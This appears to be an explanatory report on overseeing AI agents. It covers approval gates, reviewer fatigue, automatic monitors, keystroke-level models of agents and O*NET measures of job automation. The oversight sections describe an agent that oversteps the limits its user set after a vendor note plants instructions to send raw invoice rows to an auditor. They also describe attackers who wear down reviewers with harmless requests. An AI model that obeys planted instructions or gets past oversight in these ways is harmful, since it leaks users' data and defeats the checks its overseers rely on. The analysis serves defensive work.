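- Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to judge finished answers from a web-browsing agent, with three kinds of summary to help them.

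| Study | Bad cases among those shown | Bad cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Yan | 7 of 18 | About 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 of 12 | 45% with a plain prompt, 76% with the best one |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 2 of 3 | 39% to 65%, depending on the summary |

These figures aren't strictly comparable. Some of Yan's bad cases were fairly harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people allowed. Anthropic's testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with an automatic check. Still, the lowest figure comes from the only study in which bad requests were rare, and in the invoice job only one change in 200 is bad. Until the company has tested its own reviewers, perhaps by planting a few false requests, it should expect a figure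 nearer to 0.14 than to 0.8. At 0.136, the gate on bank details prevents $13.60 of losses at a cost of $4, so it is still worth keeping, but by a much smaller margin than the table suggests.

How many bad requests a reviewer catches depends heavily on what the reviewer sees. In one scenario from Hossain and colleagues, a user allows an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request itself reveals the problem. Reviewers who saw only a short description of each action caught 45% of the bad requests. They caught 57% when the prompt included the exact details of the action, and 68% when it also included the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. They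 caught the most, 76%, when the prompt combined the same facts as the log into one statement of the consequence, though the adjusted difference from the log was uncertain enough to include no effect.

Better prompts also made people refuse more good requests, from 8% with the plain prompt to 14% with the best one. The inequality leaves out the cost of these refusals. If each wrongly refused change of bank details costs the company $30 to chase the supplier, a 14% refusal rate adds about $4 per change and doubles the cost of the gate.

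People can also look carefully and still miss the error. Participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. In an earlier session, the agent compared the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium, and it often estimated the youth price when it couldn't find it. This happened in six attempts, and only three of the people noticed. A redesigned display later helped another 12 people find errors faster but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

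### Approval fatigue

*Approval fatigue* is the loss of attention from answering many prompts in a row. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At the later rate (d = 0.05), the gate on bank details prevents $5 of losses and costs $4. If d falls below 0.04, the gate costs more than it saves, and the company has to redescribe or redesign the operation.

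Knowing the risks doesn't seem to make developers supervise agents more closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of concerning practices, did so more often than those who didn't. The data are self-reported and show only an association, and heavy users may simply hear about more incidents.

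Some people stop reviewing prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions automatically, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge the action, for example because it showed a command without its effect on the files.

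*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. A company that drops a gate because a clerk has approved the same kind of request 50 times may therefore be misreading those approvals. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence from Anthropic that experienced users approve automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Some of their attention may have moved from the approval prompts to the agent's work.

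Tired reviewers also work quickly, which complicates the arithmetic. Yan's participants who were asked about every action spent about 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or 8 seconds each. At $40 an hour, an 8-second review costs $0.09, while a six-minute review costs $4. If the 8-second review catches 5% of wrong bank details, it easily passes the inequality because it prevents $5 of losses for nine cents, but $95 of the original $100 remains. A company that counts this as supervision will believe it has dealt with a risk that it has barely reduced.

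Gates that share a reviewer also affect each other. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for a set number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when all 125 test actions were sent to the reviewer, and 42% got through when only the riskiest 64% were sent. Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue rather than measuring it in people, so the simulation shows only what happens if reviewers tire in roughly this way. If they do, each use of a gate on invoice reading costs more than $4, because it also lowers d for bank details.

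One redesign would replace the clerk's approval with a check based on the confirmation call that the hierarchy already requires. The clerk would type in the account number that the supplier's contact reads out, without seeing the agent's version, and software would compare the two. The clerk couldn't complete this check just by clicking a button. It also avoids anchoring, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes as the tendency to agree with an AI system's decision when people see it before making their own. Finally, the check produces evidence about the particular case. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent missed silent defects while feeling confident, because they ran generic checks instead of generating evidence that could have exposed the fault.

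The other redesign is to have software do the reviewing. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and its rate did not fall as sessions went on. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so a person reviewing after the automatic check would have caught about 5% of those. A cheap automatic check could also be worth running on readings that would never justify a $4 review. These rates probably don't carry over to bank details, because a thief's account number looks like any other, while a dangerous command is often recognisable from its text. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

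### Where expected loss misleads

The probability of a rare failure is hard to estimate, and Annett concedes that p and c are often only estimates for lack of data. Deciding whether to gate the two invoice operations doesn't require a precise p, as the last row of the first table shows. A gate on reading would cost more than it saves at any value of p, and a gate on bank details would still break even if p were 20 times lower than the company thinks.

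For closer cases, the company can use an upper bound on p. If n independent trials produce no failures, p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To show that p is below 0.005, the company would need 600 changes of bank details without an error. At 20 changes a month, that takes two and a half years, and the company will probably have replaced the model by then. Simulated cases are faster to run but may leave out whatever makes real ones go wrong.

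Even a well-measured p doesn't determine how much review an agent needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76% reliability required people to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

A single model's errors also tend to recur. Suppose the 1,000 invoices come from five suppliers, 200 from each, and for each supplier there is a 2% chance that the agent misreads every invoice and a 98% chance that it reads them all correctly. The average is still 20 misreadings a month, but about nine months in ten would have none, and the rest would have at least 200. Testing the agent on all 1,000 invoices would amount to only five independent trials. Recurring errors also make some reviews much more valuable. A $4 gate on the first invoice in each layout guards against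 a $1,000 loss, so it prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × $1,000 × 0.8, or $16. This helps only if the layout stays the same and the reviewer passes on what they find.

Small losses can add up even when no single one justifies a gate. At $0.10 each, 1,000 readings lose the company $100 a month, as much as one change of bank details. That amount is tolerable, but if every supplier overcharged by $3 an invoice, the company would lose $3,000 a month in amounts too small for anyone to review. The company can address this by limiting the monthly total as well as the loss on a single case. The monthly limit will miss losses that nobody records, and an error in one step can carry over into later steps and appear under another heading.

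Attackers undermine the idea of p more thoroughly because they choose the case. A thief submitting false bank details picks the supplier with the largest unpaid invoice and the hour when the clerk is busiest. An attacker can also tire the reviewer with harmless requests. In Turan's simulation, an attacker who first sent 50 of them got a malicious request approved 40% of the time when the system referred 88% of routine actions to the reviewer. When the system referred only 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had sent about 100 harmless requests.

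Tests against known attacks give some reassurance. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to run 72 hidden-instruction attacks ten times each against its newer models with the automatic check on, and none succeeded. Treating these as 720 independent trials puts p below about 0.4%, but ten runs of the same attack are closely related, and counting each attack as one trial only puts p below about 4%. Neither bound covers an attacker who adapts, since the firm had tuned the attacks against an older model. It is safer to assume the attack will succeed, which means setting p to 1 and considering only the cost. Applying this assumption consistently would put a gate on nearly everything in the invoice job, because almost all of the work starts with a message from outside.

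Catastrophic costs don't average out over time. With 240 changes of bank details a year, the company should expect to lose about $24,000, or $100 per change, and has a 70% chance of making at least one wrong change. It can budget for that. An error with a one in 200,000 chance of costing $20 million has the same expected loss of $100, but if it bankrupts the company, there are no later years over which to spread the loss. The probability of such an error shouldn't decide how closely to supervise the agent, and some safety methods leave probabilities out altogether.

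The usual fix is to put a hard limit on c. The company could cap payments to any new account at $500 until the supplier's known contact confirms that the money arrived. The expected loss would then fall from $100 to $2.50 per change, and a reviewer who catches 80% of errors would save only $2 per change, so the review would no longer be worth $4. Anthropic's automatic check is similarly designed never to approve some actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so the user has to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally.

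Actions that each stay within a limit can still add up to a large loss, so the company would also need a cap on the total going to new accounts. Some limits are also hard for software to enforce. To apply "summary totals only", the software has to detect raw invoice rows in an ordinary-looking file. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When they let it block actions, the rate of unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. That would be more than good enough for misread invoices, but a loss that could close the company needs a hard limit, and a 5% failure rate is too high for one.

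## Keystroke-level models and agents that operate a computer

Whether an approval gate is worth having depends partly on how long a review takes. Of the two figures used so far for a clerk's time, six minutes was an assumption and eight seconds was measured on a different task. The *keystroke-level model* can estimate such times from a description of the screen, before anyone has done the work. It works at the level of single key presses and mouse movements, as do AI agents that operate a computer from screenshots.

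### Goals, methods and selection rules

The keystroke-level model belongs to a family called GOMS, for goals, operators, methods and selection rules. Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell developed GOMS in the 1970s at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto to describe how practised people use text editors. A goal is what the user wants to achieve, and it can contain subgoals. An *elementary operator* is the smallest unit of activity the analyst counts, such as a key press or a glance at the screen. A method is a sequence of steps that reaches a goal. If the user knows several methods for the same goal, the analyst uses selection rules to predict which one they will choose.

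*Studies in the Psychology of Computer Text Editing Systems* (Card, 1978) describes an early editor in which users could reach the next correction in a document by stepping down a line at a time or by searching for a piece of text. One user stepped down if the correction was fewer than five lines away and otherwise searched, and this rule predicted about nine in ten of that user's choices. The rule resembles a selective plan in hierarchical task analysis, except that it predicts a person's choices instead of prescribing them.

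The keystroke-level model, which *A Guide to GOMS Model Usability* describes as the simplest form of GOMS, does without selection rules. The analyst writes down one sequence of actions and adds up the times:

T = n(K)·t(K) + n(P)·t(P) + n(H)·t(H) + n(M)·t(M) + D + R

Here n is how often each elementary operator occurs and t is how long it takes. K is a key press or mouse click, P is pointing with the mouse, H is moving a hand between mouse and keyboard, M is mental preparation for the next step, D is drawing with the mouse, and R is waiting for the computer. DePaul University's *Constants and Rules for performing a GOMS Keystroke Analysis* gives standard values of 0.2 seconds for K, 1.1 for P, 0.4 for H and 1.35 for M.

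Suppose a clerk at the invoice company enters a supplier's new eight-digit account number, starting with one hand on the mouse.

| Step | Elementary operators | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Think about what to do | M | 1.35 |
| Point at the account field | P | 1.10 |
| Click | K | 0.20 |
| Move the hand to the keyboard | H | 0.40 |
| Think of the number | M | 1.35 |
| Type eight digits | 8 × K | 1.60 |
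| Total | | 6.00 |

An analyst can work out the physical actions from the design of the screen, but has to infer the thinking. Under DePaul's rules, the analyst first puts an M before every key press, click and pointing movement, for a total of ten in this case. The analyst then removes the M before the click, because someone who points at a field already expects to click on it, and all but the first M within the number, because people think of a number as one unit. Keeping all ten would raise the estimate to 16.8 seconds.

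Typing speed also matters. *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times* (Kieras, 1993) gives a range of 0.12 seconds per key press for an expert typist to 1.2 seconds for someone unfamiliar with the keyboard. At the slowest speed, entering the account number takes 14 seconds.

Designers use such sums to compare designs before building them. Kieras works through a proposal to add a "delete" command to a menu on the Macintosh, so that people don't have to drag files to the trash can. The physical actions alone take 3.5 seconds for dragging and 4.8 seconds for the menu, so the new command is slower unless a window covers the trash can.

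### How far to trust the estimates

Card, Moran and Newell (1983), in *The Psychology of Human-Computer Interaction*, tested the keystroke-level model on 32 tasks in 10 computer systems. Its predictions were typically off by about 20%. Errors partly cancel over several tasks, so the expected error for a set of five falls to about 9%. These figures apply only to experts who make no mistakes and follow a method the analyst has specified.

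Leaving out mistakes is a serious restriction. In his earlier study, Card recorded a highly skilled secretary correcting a manuscript. She had to undo an error in 25 of 70 corrections. Those 25 took about 24 seconds each, twice as long as the others, and accounted for more than half of her total time.

The M is also a rough approximation. Card and colleagues had an experienced user make the same edit 1,100 times. The model's total was within 2% of her time on her first error-free attempt, but she paused to think 13 times, while the model predicted seven longer pauses. By attempt 527, her thinking time had dropped to 35% of the prediction. A clerk who approves similar requests all day will probably speed up too, and timing alone can't show whether the clerk has become more skilled or has stopped reading the requests.

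Card tested whether a finer analysis predicts better by describing the secretary's work at nine grain sizes. The coarsest treated each correction as a single elementary operator lasting about 11 seconds, and the finest used glances, hand movements and bursts of typing that averaged about half a second. When the model was given the sequence of actions she had actually used, finer analysis cut the error in predicted times from about 40% to 20%. When the model had to predict the sequence as well, the error was about 30% at almost every grain size. The finer models were more detailed but also made more mistakes about what she would do next, such as when she would look back at the manuscript.

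Card notes that the corrections were all small and similar, so there was little variation for the finer models to explain. Even so, the result is discouraging for anyone hoping to predict an agent's behaviour click by click, because an agent chooses its own sequence of actions.

### Project Ernestine

GOMS had a much larger test at New England Telephone, which was deciding whether to buy new workstations for the staff who helped callers place collect and calling-card calls. Each second saved per call was worth about $3 million a year, according to *Project Ernestine* (Gray, John and Atwood, 1993). The new workstation needed fewer key presses on most calls and filled the screen faster. A simple calculation based on those advantages predicted that it would cut the time per call by almost 20%.

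Gray and colleagues modelled the calls from the manufacturer's specifications for the new workstation, without seeing any field data. The staff listened, talked, read and typed at the same time, so adding up the time for every action would have overstated the length of a call. The researchers instead drew each call as a schedule of overlapping activities and found the critical path, the longest chain of activities that had to follow one another. Removing a key press saves no time if the person would have been waiting for the caller to finish speaking anyway.

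Their models predicted that the new workstation would be slower. The company's four-month trial, in which staff handled 72,450 real calls, confirmed this. The new workstation added roughly two thirds of a second per call, which would have cost the company almost $2 million a year in extra working time. Performance on the new workstation settled after the first month, so lack of practice is unlikely to explain the difference.

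This is good evidence for GOMS, since the models predicted the right direction when the obvious calculation got it wrong. But the work suited the method unusually well, because staff handled hundreds of similar calls a day, made few errors and seldom had more than one way to handle a call. That description fits entering a bank account number but not settling a mismatch with a supplier.

### When the user is an agent

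Most of the standard values don't apply when the user is an agent, which has no hand to move and can enter eight digits in a single action. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2026) timed two agents on 39 of the 369 tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark that uses ordinary desktop applications. One agent spent 87% of its time planning the next step or reflecting on the last one, and less than 2% carrying out actions. The other spent 97% of its time generating plans and choosing among them. An agent took 12 minutes to change the line spacing of two paragraphs, a job that the researchers think should take a person under 30 seconds.

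Abhyankar and colleagues also worked out by hand the steps needed for each of the 369 tasks and compared them with the records of 16 agents. Even the best agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. Many of the extra steps were repeated actions. They report in their conference slides that when an agent failed after 50 or more steps, 66% of the steps were loops, such as clicking the same wrong place again.

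Steps late in a task could take three times as long as early ones, because the agent sent the model a record of everything it had done so far. This violates the GOMS assumption that an elementary operator takes the same time wherever it occurs.

The two timed agents used models from 2025, and newer ones are much faster. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) measured GPT-6 Astra on 50 OSWorld tasks chosen to represent the full set. At a low reasoning setting, the model scored 90.8% (the human reference score for the benchmark is 72.4%) and took about 90 seconds per task. Only about 13 of those seconds were spent operating the screen and returning screenshots.

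Cutting an agent's thinking doesn't necessarily save time, whereas removing an M (mental preparation) from a keystroke-level model always shortens the predicted time. Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 492 seconds per task at its low reasoning setting and 268 at medium. It also scored much higher at medium. With less reasoning, it repeated actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations.

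OSWorld's tasks are fairly short, but the 108 workflows in the newer OSWorld 2.0 take people a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged about 318 tool calls per workflow, compared with about 30 per task in the original benchmark. Aggarwal and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, earned 76.9% of the available credit on 52 of the newer tasks, in about 21 minutes per task.

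An analyst can't realistically write down 318 tool calls in advance and expect the agent to follow them. Approving each call isn't practical either, because at 8 seconds per call, the pace of Yan's participants, it would take 42 minutes, nearly half the time a person needs to do the work.

### Interfaces that do not wait

In the keystroke-level model, R is the time a person spends waiting for the computer. An agent often has the opposite problem, because the screen can change while the model is still working out what to do. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, distinguish four resulting failures:

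- *Missed*: something relevant disappears before the agent sees it.
- *Stale*: the agent acts on an old picture of the screen when a newer one is available.
- *Invalidated*: the action is right when the agent commits to it but wrong by the time the application receives it.
- *Late*: the action arrives after the deadline.

One study tested agents on five small tasks, such as clicking a notification before it disappears. Shown the same changing pictures, an agent succeeded 96% of the time when its chance to respond did not expire and 29% of the time when it could expire. In another task, the agent had to click a moving balloon. At higher speeds, it always missed. When software moved the pending click to the balloon's latest position, the agent always hit, although it responded no sooner.

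Chen and Wang built these tasks to change quickly, so the percentages are weak evidence about a supplier database. The invalidated failure could still occur there. If a list of suppliers re-sorts itself while the agent is selecting its next action, a click meant for one supplier may open another's record.

A faster connection to the screen doesn't necessarily make an agent faster. When Aggarwal and colleagues cut the delay between an action and the next screenshot from 2 or 3 seconds to less than 0.03, GPT-6 Astra's average time per task rose from 89.5 to 99 seconds, because it sometimes received a screenshot before the application had responded. For example, after it opened a "Save As" window, the screenshot didn't show the window, and the model requested another 5.8 seconds later.

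### Counting thinking and typing separately

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, adapted the keystroke-level model to agents. They wanted to measure how hard a program is to use by having an agent use it. Their programs run in a terminal, a text window that people mostly control from the keyboard, so pointing and hand movements drop out. The adapted model, Agent-KLM, doesn't predict time. It records two totals over the turns of a task:

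interpretation cost = tokens(1) + tokens(2) + tokens(3) + …

operation cost = keys(1) + keys(2) + keys(3) + …

The tokens are the pieces of text the language model generates while reasoning about what to do. The keys are key events, including those for Shift and similar keys, so "Abc" counts as four. Hu and colleagues keep the two counts separate because their units differ.

The researchers prepared 84 tasks in 15 programs. Six experienced terminal users attempted every task, and an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted each one three times. Both could use only the keyboard. For people, who don't produce reasoning tokens, the researchers measured the time from the first screen to submission.

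| Measure | People | Agent | Rank correlation across tasks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 76.4% | 82.9% | 0.35 (−0.03 to 0.57) |
| Interpretation | 57 seconds | 18,290 tokens | 0.62 (0.20 to 0.75) |
| Key events | 43 | 34 | 0.77 (0.46 to 0.88) |

The overall success rates were similar, but people and the agent often failed at different tasks. On five tasks the agent usually succeeded where people usually failed, and on six it was the other way round. If this holds more widely, the invoice company can't assume that the agent will be reliable wherever the clerk is, and has to test the agent on each operation.

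The correlation of 0.35 is less certain than the table might suggest, because its interval includes both zero and a fairly strong relationship. The agent attempted each task only three times, so its success rate on a task can take just four values, and such a coarse measure tends to weaken a correlation. Hu and colleagues also found no significant correlation in four other set-ups, though all of them used DeepSeek models and the same six people.

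The stronger correlations also call for some caution. A task that calls for long text requires many key presses from anyone, and the correlation was 0.89 for letters and symbols alone but 0.48 for all other keys together. Letters and symbols made up 74% of the agent's key events and 43% of people's, while navigation keys made up 14% of the agent's and 42% of people's. The measure of interpretation for people includes the time they spent typing, so it doesn't measure thought alone.

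One of the study's examples is relevant to the feedback column of the invoice hierarchy. The agent used two versions of a program to add a line to a card and succeeded every time with both. It used about 1,500 reasoning tokens with the version that displayed a message naming the changed file, and 61,400 with the other. Hu and colleagues picked the example to illustrate their point, so the usual saving is probably smaller, but the example suggests that clear evidence of success helps the agent as well as whoever checks its work.

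### Pricing a check and finding the click that commits

With keystroke-level estimates, the company can compare the cost of checking the agent's work with the cost of doing it. Suppose an invoice has ten fields of eight characters. If each field takes 6 seconds, as in the worked case, and the clerk's hand returns to the mouse between fields, typing them all takes about 64 seconds, or $0.71 at $40 an hour. A six-minute review costs $4, more than five times as much. A quick comparison, with one mental operator (M) per field and a click to approve, takes about 15 seconds and costs $0.16. Even that is more than the expected loss of $0.10 from a misreading, so a gate on invoice reading would still cost more than it saves.

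The calculation is very different for bank details. Clicking "approve" takes one M, one P and one K, or 2.65 seconds. Typing the account number that the supplier's contact reads out over the telephone takes 6 seconds. The extra 3.35 seconds cost less than four cents per change, and 20 changes a month add about a minute to the clerk's work. The company needs the telephone call anyway, so this much stronger check adds almost no cost.

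These are minimum times for the mechanical part of a check. Kieras intends the M to cover routine thinking, such as finding something on the screen, but not problem-solving. Deciding whether an email really came from the supplier could take minutes or require another call. The company can still use the minimum times to spot poor reviews. If a clerk regularly approves changes in about 2 seconds, the company has reason to doubt that the clerk is comparing the numbers, though practice and a pointer already resting on the button would each lower the minimum.

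Keystroke-level analysis can also identify the exact action that commits the company. In the hierarchy, "bank details are current" is a single leaf operation, which at keystroke level consists of opening the record, clicking the field, typing eight digits and clicking "Save". The clerk or agent can usually abandon the change without consequences until that last click, so the approval gate belongs immediately before it. Kieras puts an M there too, because people often pause to check an entry before confirming it, although experienced users tend to skip the check. Someone has to test the actual program to find out which action commits the change, because some programs save it as soon as the user leaves the field, which may happen when they press Tab.

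An agent can also send several actions at once, which would leave no place for a gate between typing the last digit and clicking "Save". When Aggarwal and colleagues limited GPT-6 Astra to one action per response, its OSWorld score stayed at 91.6%, but its average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds. The company needs to send only the committing click separately, which should add much less time. Just before that click, software should also check that the record still shows the supplier and account number the clerk approved, in case the screen changed during the decision. If the agent updates the database directly instead of through a screen, the tool call that writes the record is the commitment, and there are no keystrokes to analyse.

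Time and number of key presses don't show which commitments are dangerous. Typing a thief's account number takes the same 6 seconds as typing the supplier's. By either measure, a long note in a supplier's record would seem more important than the click that redirects the supplier's payments.

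## O*NET task statements and the measurement of job automation

Economists who study automation compare hundreds of occupations and can't analyse each one in detail, so they need much larger units than the roughly one-second actions in keystroke-level models. Most use O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks of 923 occupations. They give each task an *exposure* score, which estimates how far AI could speed it up or take it over. Many of these scores are public and cover most kinds of work, so a company could easily mistake them for a list of tasks to hand to an agent.

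### How the database describes work

A task statement is usually one sentence that starts with a verb, such as "Calculate valve areas from blood flow velocity measurements" for cardiologists. O*NET release 30.2, which several of the studies below use, lists 18,796 statements (O*NET, 2026). For most tasks, people who do the job report whether the task is relevant to them, how important it is on a five-point scale, and how often they do it, from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". The samples can be small. An estimated 83% of workers in one job do a particular task daily, but only 61 people answered, and the 95% interval runs from 50% to 96%.

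According to O*NET's *Task Statements*, each task belongs to exactly one occupation and is either core or supplemental. A task is core if at least 67% of workers call it relevant and its average importance is at least 3. A task that few people in the occupation do is therefore supplemental, however important it is. For example, handling changes of bank details would be supplemental if only one in three accounts clerks did it.

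To show what occupations have in common, O*NET also groups tasks into broader activities. The current release, 31.0, links its 18,838 task statements to 2,087 detailed work activities, which fall under 332 intermediate activities and 41 general ones. These layers sort tasks by kind, so everything under the general activity "getting information" is a way of getting information. A hierarchical task analysis instead divides a task into parts, such as the suboperations that together get an invoice paid.

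### From a statement to a score

Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published the most widely used rubric in 2023. They asked whether access to a language model could at least halve the time a task takes, at equal quality. Human raters and GPT-4 used this test to sort 19,265 tasks into four classes.

| Class | What it takes to halve the time | Score |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | No available system can do it | 0 |
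| E1 | The AI system alone | 1 |
| E2 | Additional software built around the system | 0.5 |
| E3 | The ability to interpret images | 0.5 |

None of the studies here includes a task statement about accounts payable, but *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) quotes a similar one for sales representatives: "Maintain customer records using automated systems". This is part 4 of the invoice job, with suppliers in place of customers. A chatbot in 2023 could draft a new entry but could not open or save the record. A rater who thought connecting it to the database would halve the time the task takes would have chosen E2, which scores 0.5.

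The same statement could score higher today because Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, updated the rubric so that E1 covers an agent with ordinary browser and office tools. If the records are in a web application that the agent can operate, the task may now be E1 and score 1. If the agent needs a special connection to the company's systems, the score stays at 0.5. A rater can't tell from the words "automated systems" which case applies.

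To score an occupation, Mouchel and colleagues multiply each task's score by the share of working time it takes, which they estimate from workers' answers about frequency, and add up the results:

exposure = share(1)·score(1) + share(2)·score(2) + share(3)·score(3) + …

Suppose the five parts of the invoice job made up one clerk's whole occupation. With invented time shares and plausible classes, the calculation looks like this:

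| Part | Share of time | Class | Score | Share × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the invoice | 0.25 | E1 | 1 | 0.250 |
| 2. Match it to an order | 0.25 | E2 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 3. Settle mismatches by email | 0.30 | E1 | 1 | 0.300 |
| 4. Update supplier records | 0.05 | E2 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| 5. Schedule payment | 0.15 | E2 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | 0.775 |

A score of 0.775 would make this a highly exposed occupation. The score measures where AI could save a good deal of time, so it doesn't mean that an agent could do 77.5% of the job. Raising Part 4's score from 0 to 1 would add only 0.05 to the total, although a wrong change of bank details is the most expensive mistake in the job.

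### How much depends on the scoring choices

A language model that labels tasks from the statements alone is not very consistent. In their May study, Mouchel and colleagues found that more than 20% of labels changed when they raised the model's temperature, a setting that makes its output more random, from 0 to 1. Fewer than 1.6% changed when they also gave the models survey data on working conditions, instructions for reasoning about the task, and passages from a collection of about 34,000 news articles and 19,000 research abstracts.

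Stable labels can still be wrong, for example if a model draws the same conclusion every time from an overenthusiastic news story. Human annotators and automatic judges did prefer the evidence-based label in over 72% of the cases where the two methods disagreed, which suggests that the evidence helped. But a larger November study by the same researchers found that such evidence mainly lowered the scores and did little to improve the ranking of tasks.

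For *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven models label all 18,796 tasks. They also produced a version that gives more weight to the models whose scores best match recorded use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Then they varied the credit for E2 and E3, which Eloundou and colleagues had set at 0.5. The table shows how many million US workers are in occupations that score above 0.5.

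| Credit for E2 and E3 | 2023 ratings | New ratings | New ratings, weighted by Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

With no credit, more workers are exposed under the new ratings than under the 2023 ratings, and with full credit, far fewer are. This is because the 2023 ratings put 41.4% of tasks in E2 or E3, while the new models put only 12% to 24% there, and most of them put more tasks in E1. Data can't determine the right credit, because it depends on how much a saving should count today if it requires software that nobody has built. The invoice company's problem is easier because it knows whether its agent is connected to the supplier database.

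The ranking of occupations changes less than the count. The rank correlation between the 2023 ratings and the version weighted by Claude use is 0.92 at a credit of 0.5 and at full credit, but 0.54 if only direct exposure counts. Even at 0.5, some occupations move considerably. Court reporters fall from 0.96 to 0.21, and paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86.

### Measuring what people use AI for

Another approach is to look at what people already ask AI to do. In its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) uses software to match conversations with Claude to occupational tasks, without revealing what any one person wrote. Its researchers also developed a measure of *observed exposure*. A task scores 0 if it has fewer than 100 recorded uses or if its 2023 exposure score was below 0.5. Otherwise the score is

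0.5 + 0.5·a

where a is the share of uses in which Claude does the work with little input from the person. If that share is 60%, the task scores 0.8. The second condition ties the measure to the older ratings. A task that GPT-4 placed in E0 in 2023 scores 0 however often people now use Claude for it.

*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) analysed 1.9 million queries that people and companies sent to Claude between 4 and 11 August 2025. It found no queries for 15,229 of 17,659 O*NET tasks, or 86% (the paper says 85%). The 643 most common tasks averaged 1,829 queries each.

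The data don't show that AI can't do the other tasks, because they cover only one week and one company's products, and they count each query towards a single task even if it involves several. Use has also spread since then. The Decoder reports that the ten most common tasks made up 19% of traffic on Claude.ai in February 2026, down from 24% three months earlier. Steele and Cruz assume that AI could do 5% of the work in unused tasks and up to 80% in the most used ones, but these percentages are judgements, and frequent use alone doesn't establish them.

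The latest edition of the Economic Index, from June 2026, adds a survey of about 9,700 Claude users. They reported that AI could do more of their work on its own than observed exposure suggested, but less than the theoretical scores suggested. Both gaps are plausible, since usage records miss use elsewhere and the theoretical scores include savings not yet achieved. However, the respondents were not typical workers, as about 30% had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US employees.

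Anthropic also found that people delegate the same kind of work to very different degrees. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of exchange in its chat and office products, while the median session in Claude Code, its coding agent, contained one prompt from a person. Anthropic attributes about two thirds of the overall difference in autonomy between the products to people delegating more of the work on the same tasks. A single score for a task therefore can't measure how much an agent does alone, because that depends partly on the product.

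*Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) studies *skill files*, written instructions that teach an agent a particular piece of work, because setting up an agent to do a task repeatedly takes more commitment than trying a chatbot once. The researchers started with 3.8 million files from public code repositories on GitHub and kept about 888,000 that were usable, distinct and related to work. They used software to measure how close each file's description was in meaning to the O*NET task statements, then averaged the results for each of 748 occupations, giving more weight to important tasks.

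The resulting index follows measures of what AI can technically do more closely than it follows chatbot use. It rises with pay among occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, but falls as pay rises among those that require a master's degree or more. Lee and colleagues suggest that highly paid professionals may do work that is hard to specify in advance, or may have more say over whether to write it down for an agent, but their data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

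Skill files are better evidence of an intention to delegate than chat records, although they come mostly from technically skilled early adopters. A public file shows that someone wrote instructions for an agent, but not whether the agent carried them out well or was allowed to finish without a check. The full instructions may include something close to a plan, in the sense of hierarchical task analysis, but the index relies on the file's short description because that part resembles a task statement.

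### What a statement leaves out

The task statement "Maintain customer records using automated systems" contains no plan for when to make a change or what should happen to payments while a change is waiting for confirmation. It also contains no feedback, which weakens the exposure test because the rubric requires equal quality, and a rater who sees only the statement has to guess what a good result would be. An agent easily passes if a good result is a saved record, but if a known contact at the supplier has to confirm the account number, most of the task time may be spent on a phone call that the agent doesn't shorten.

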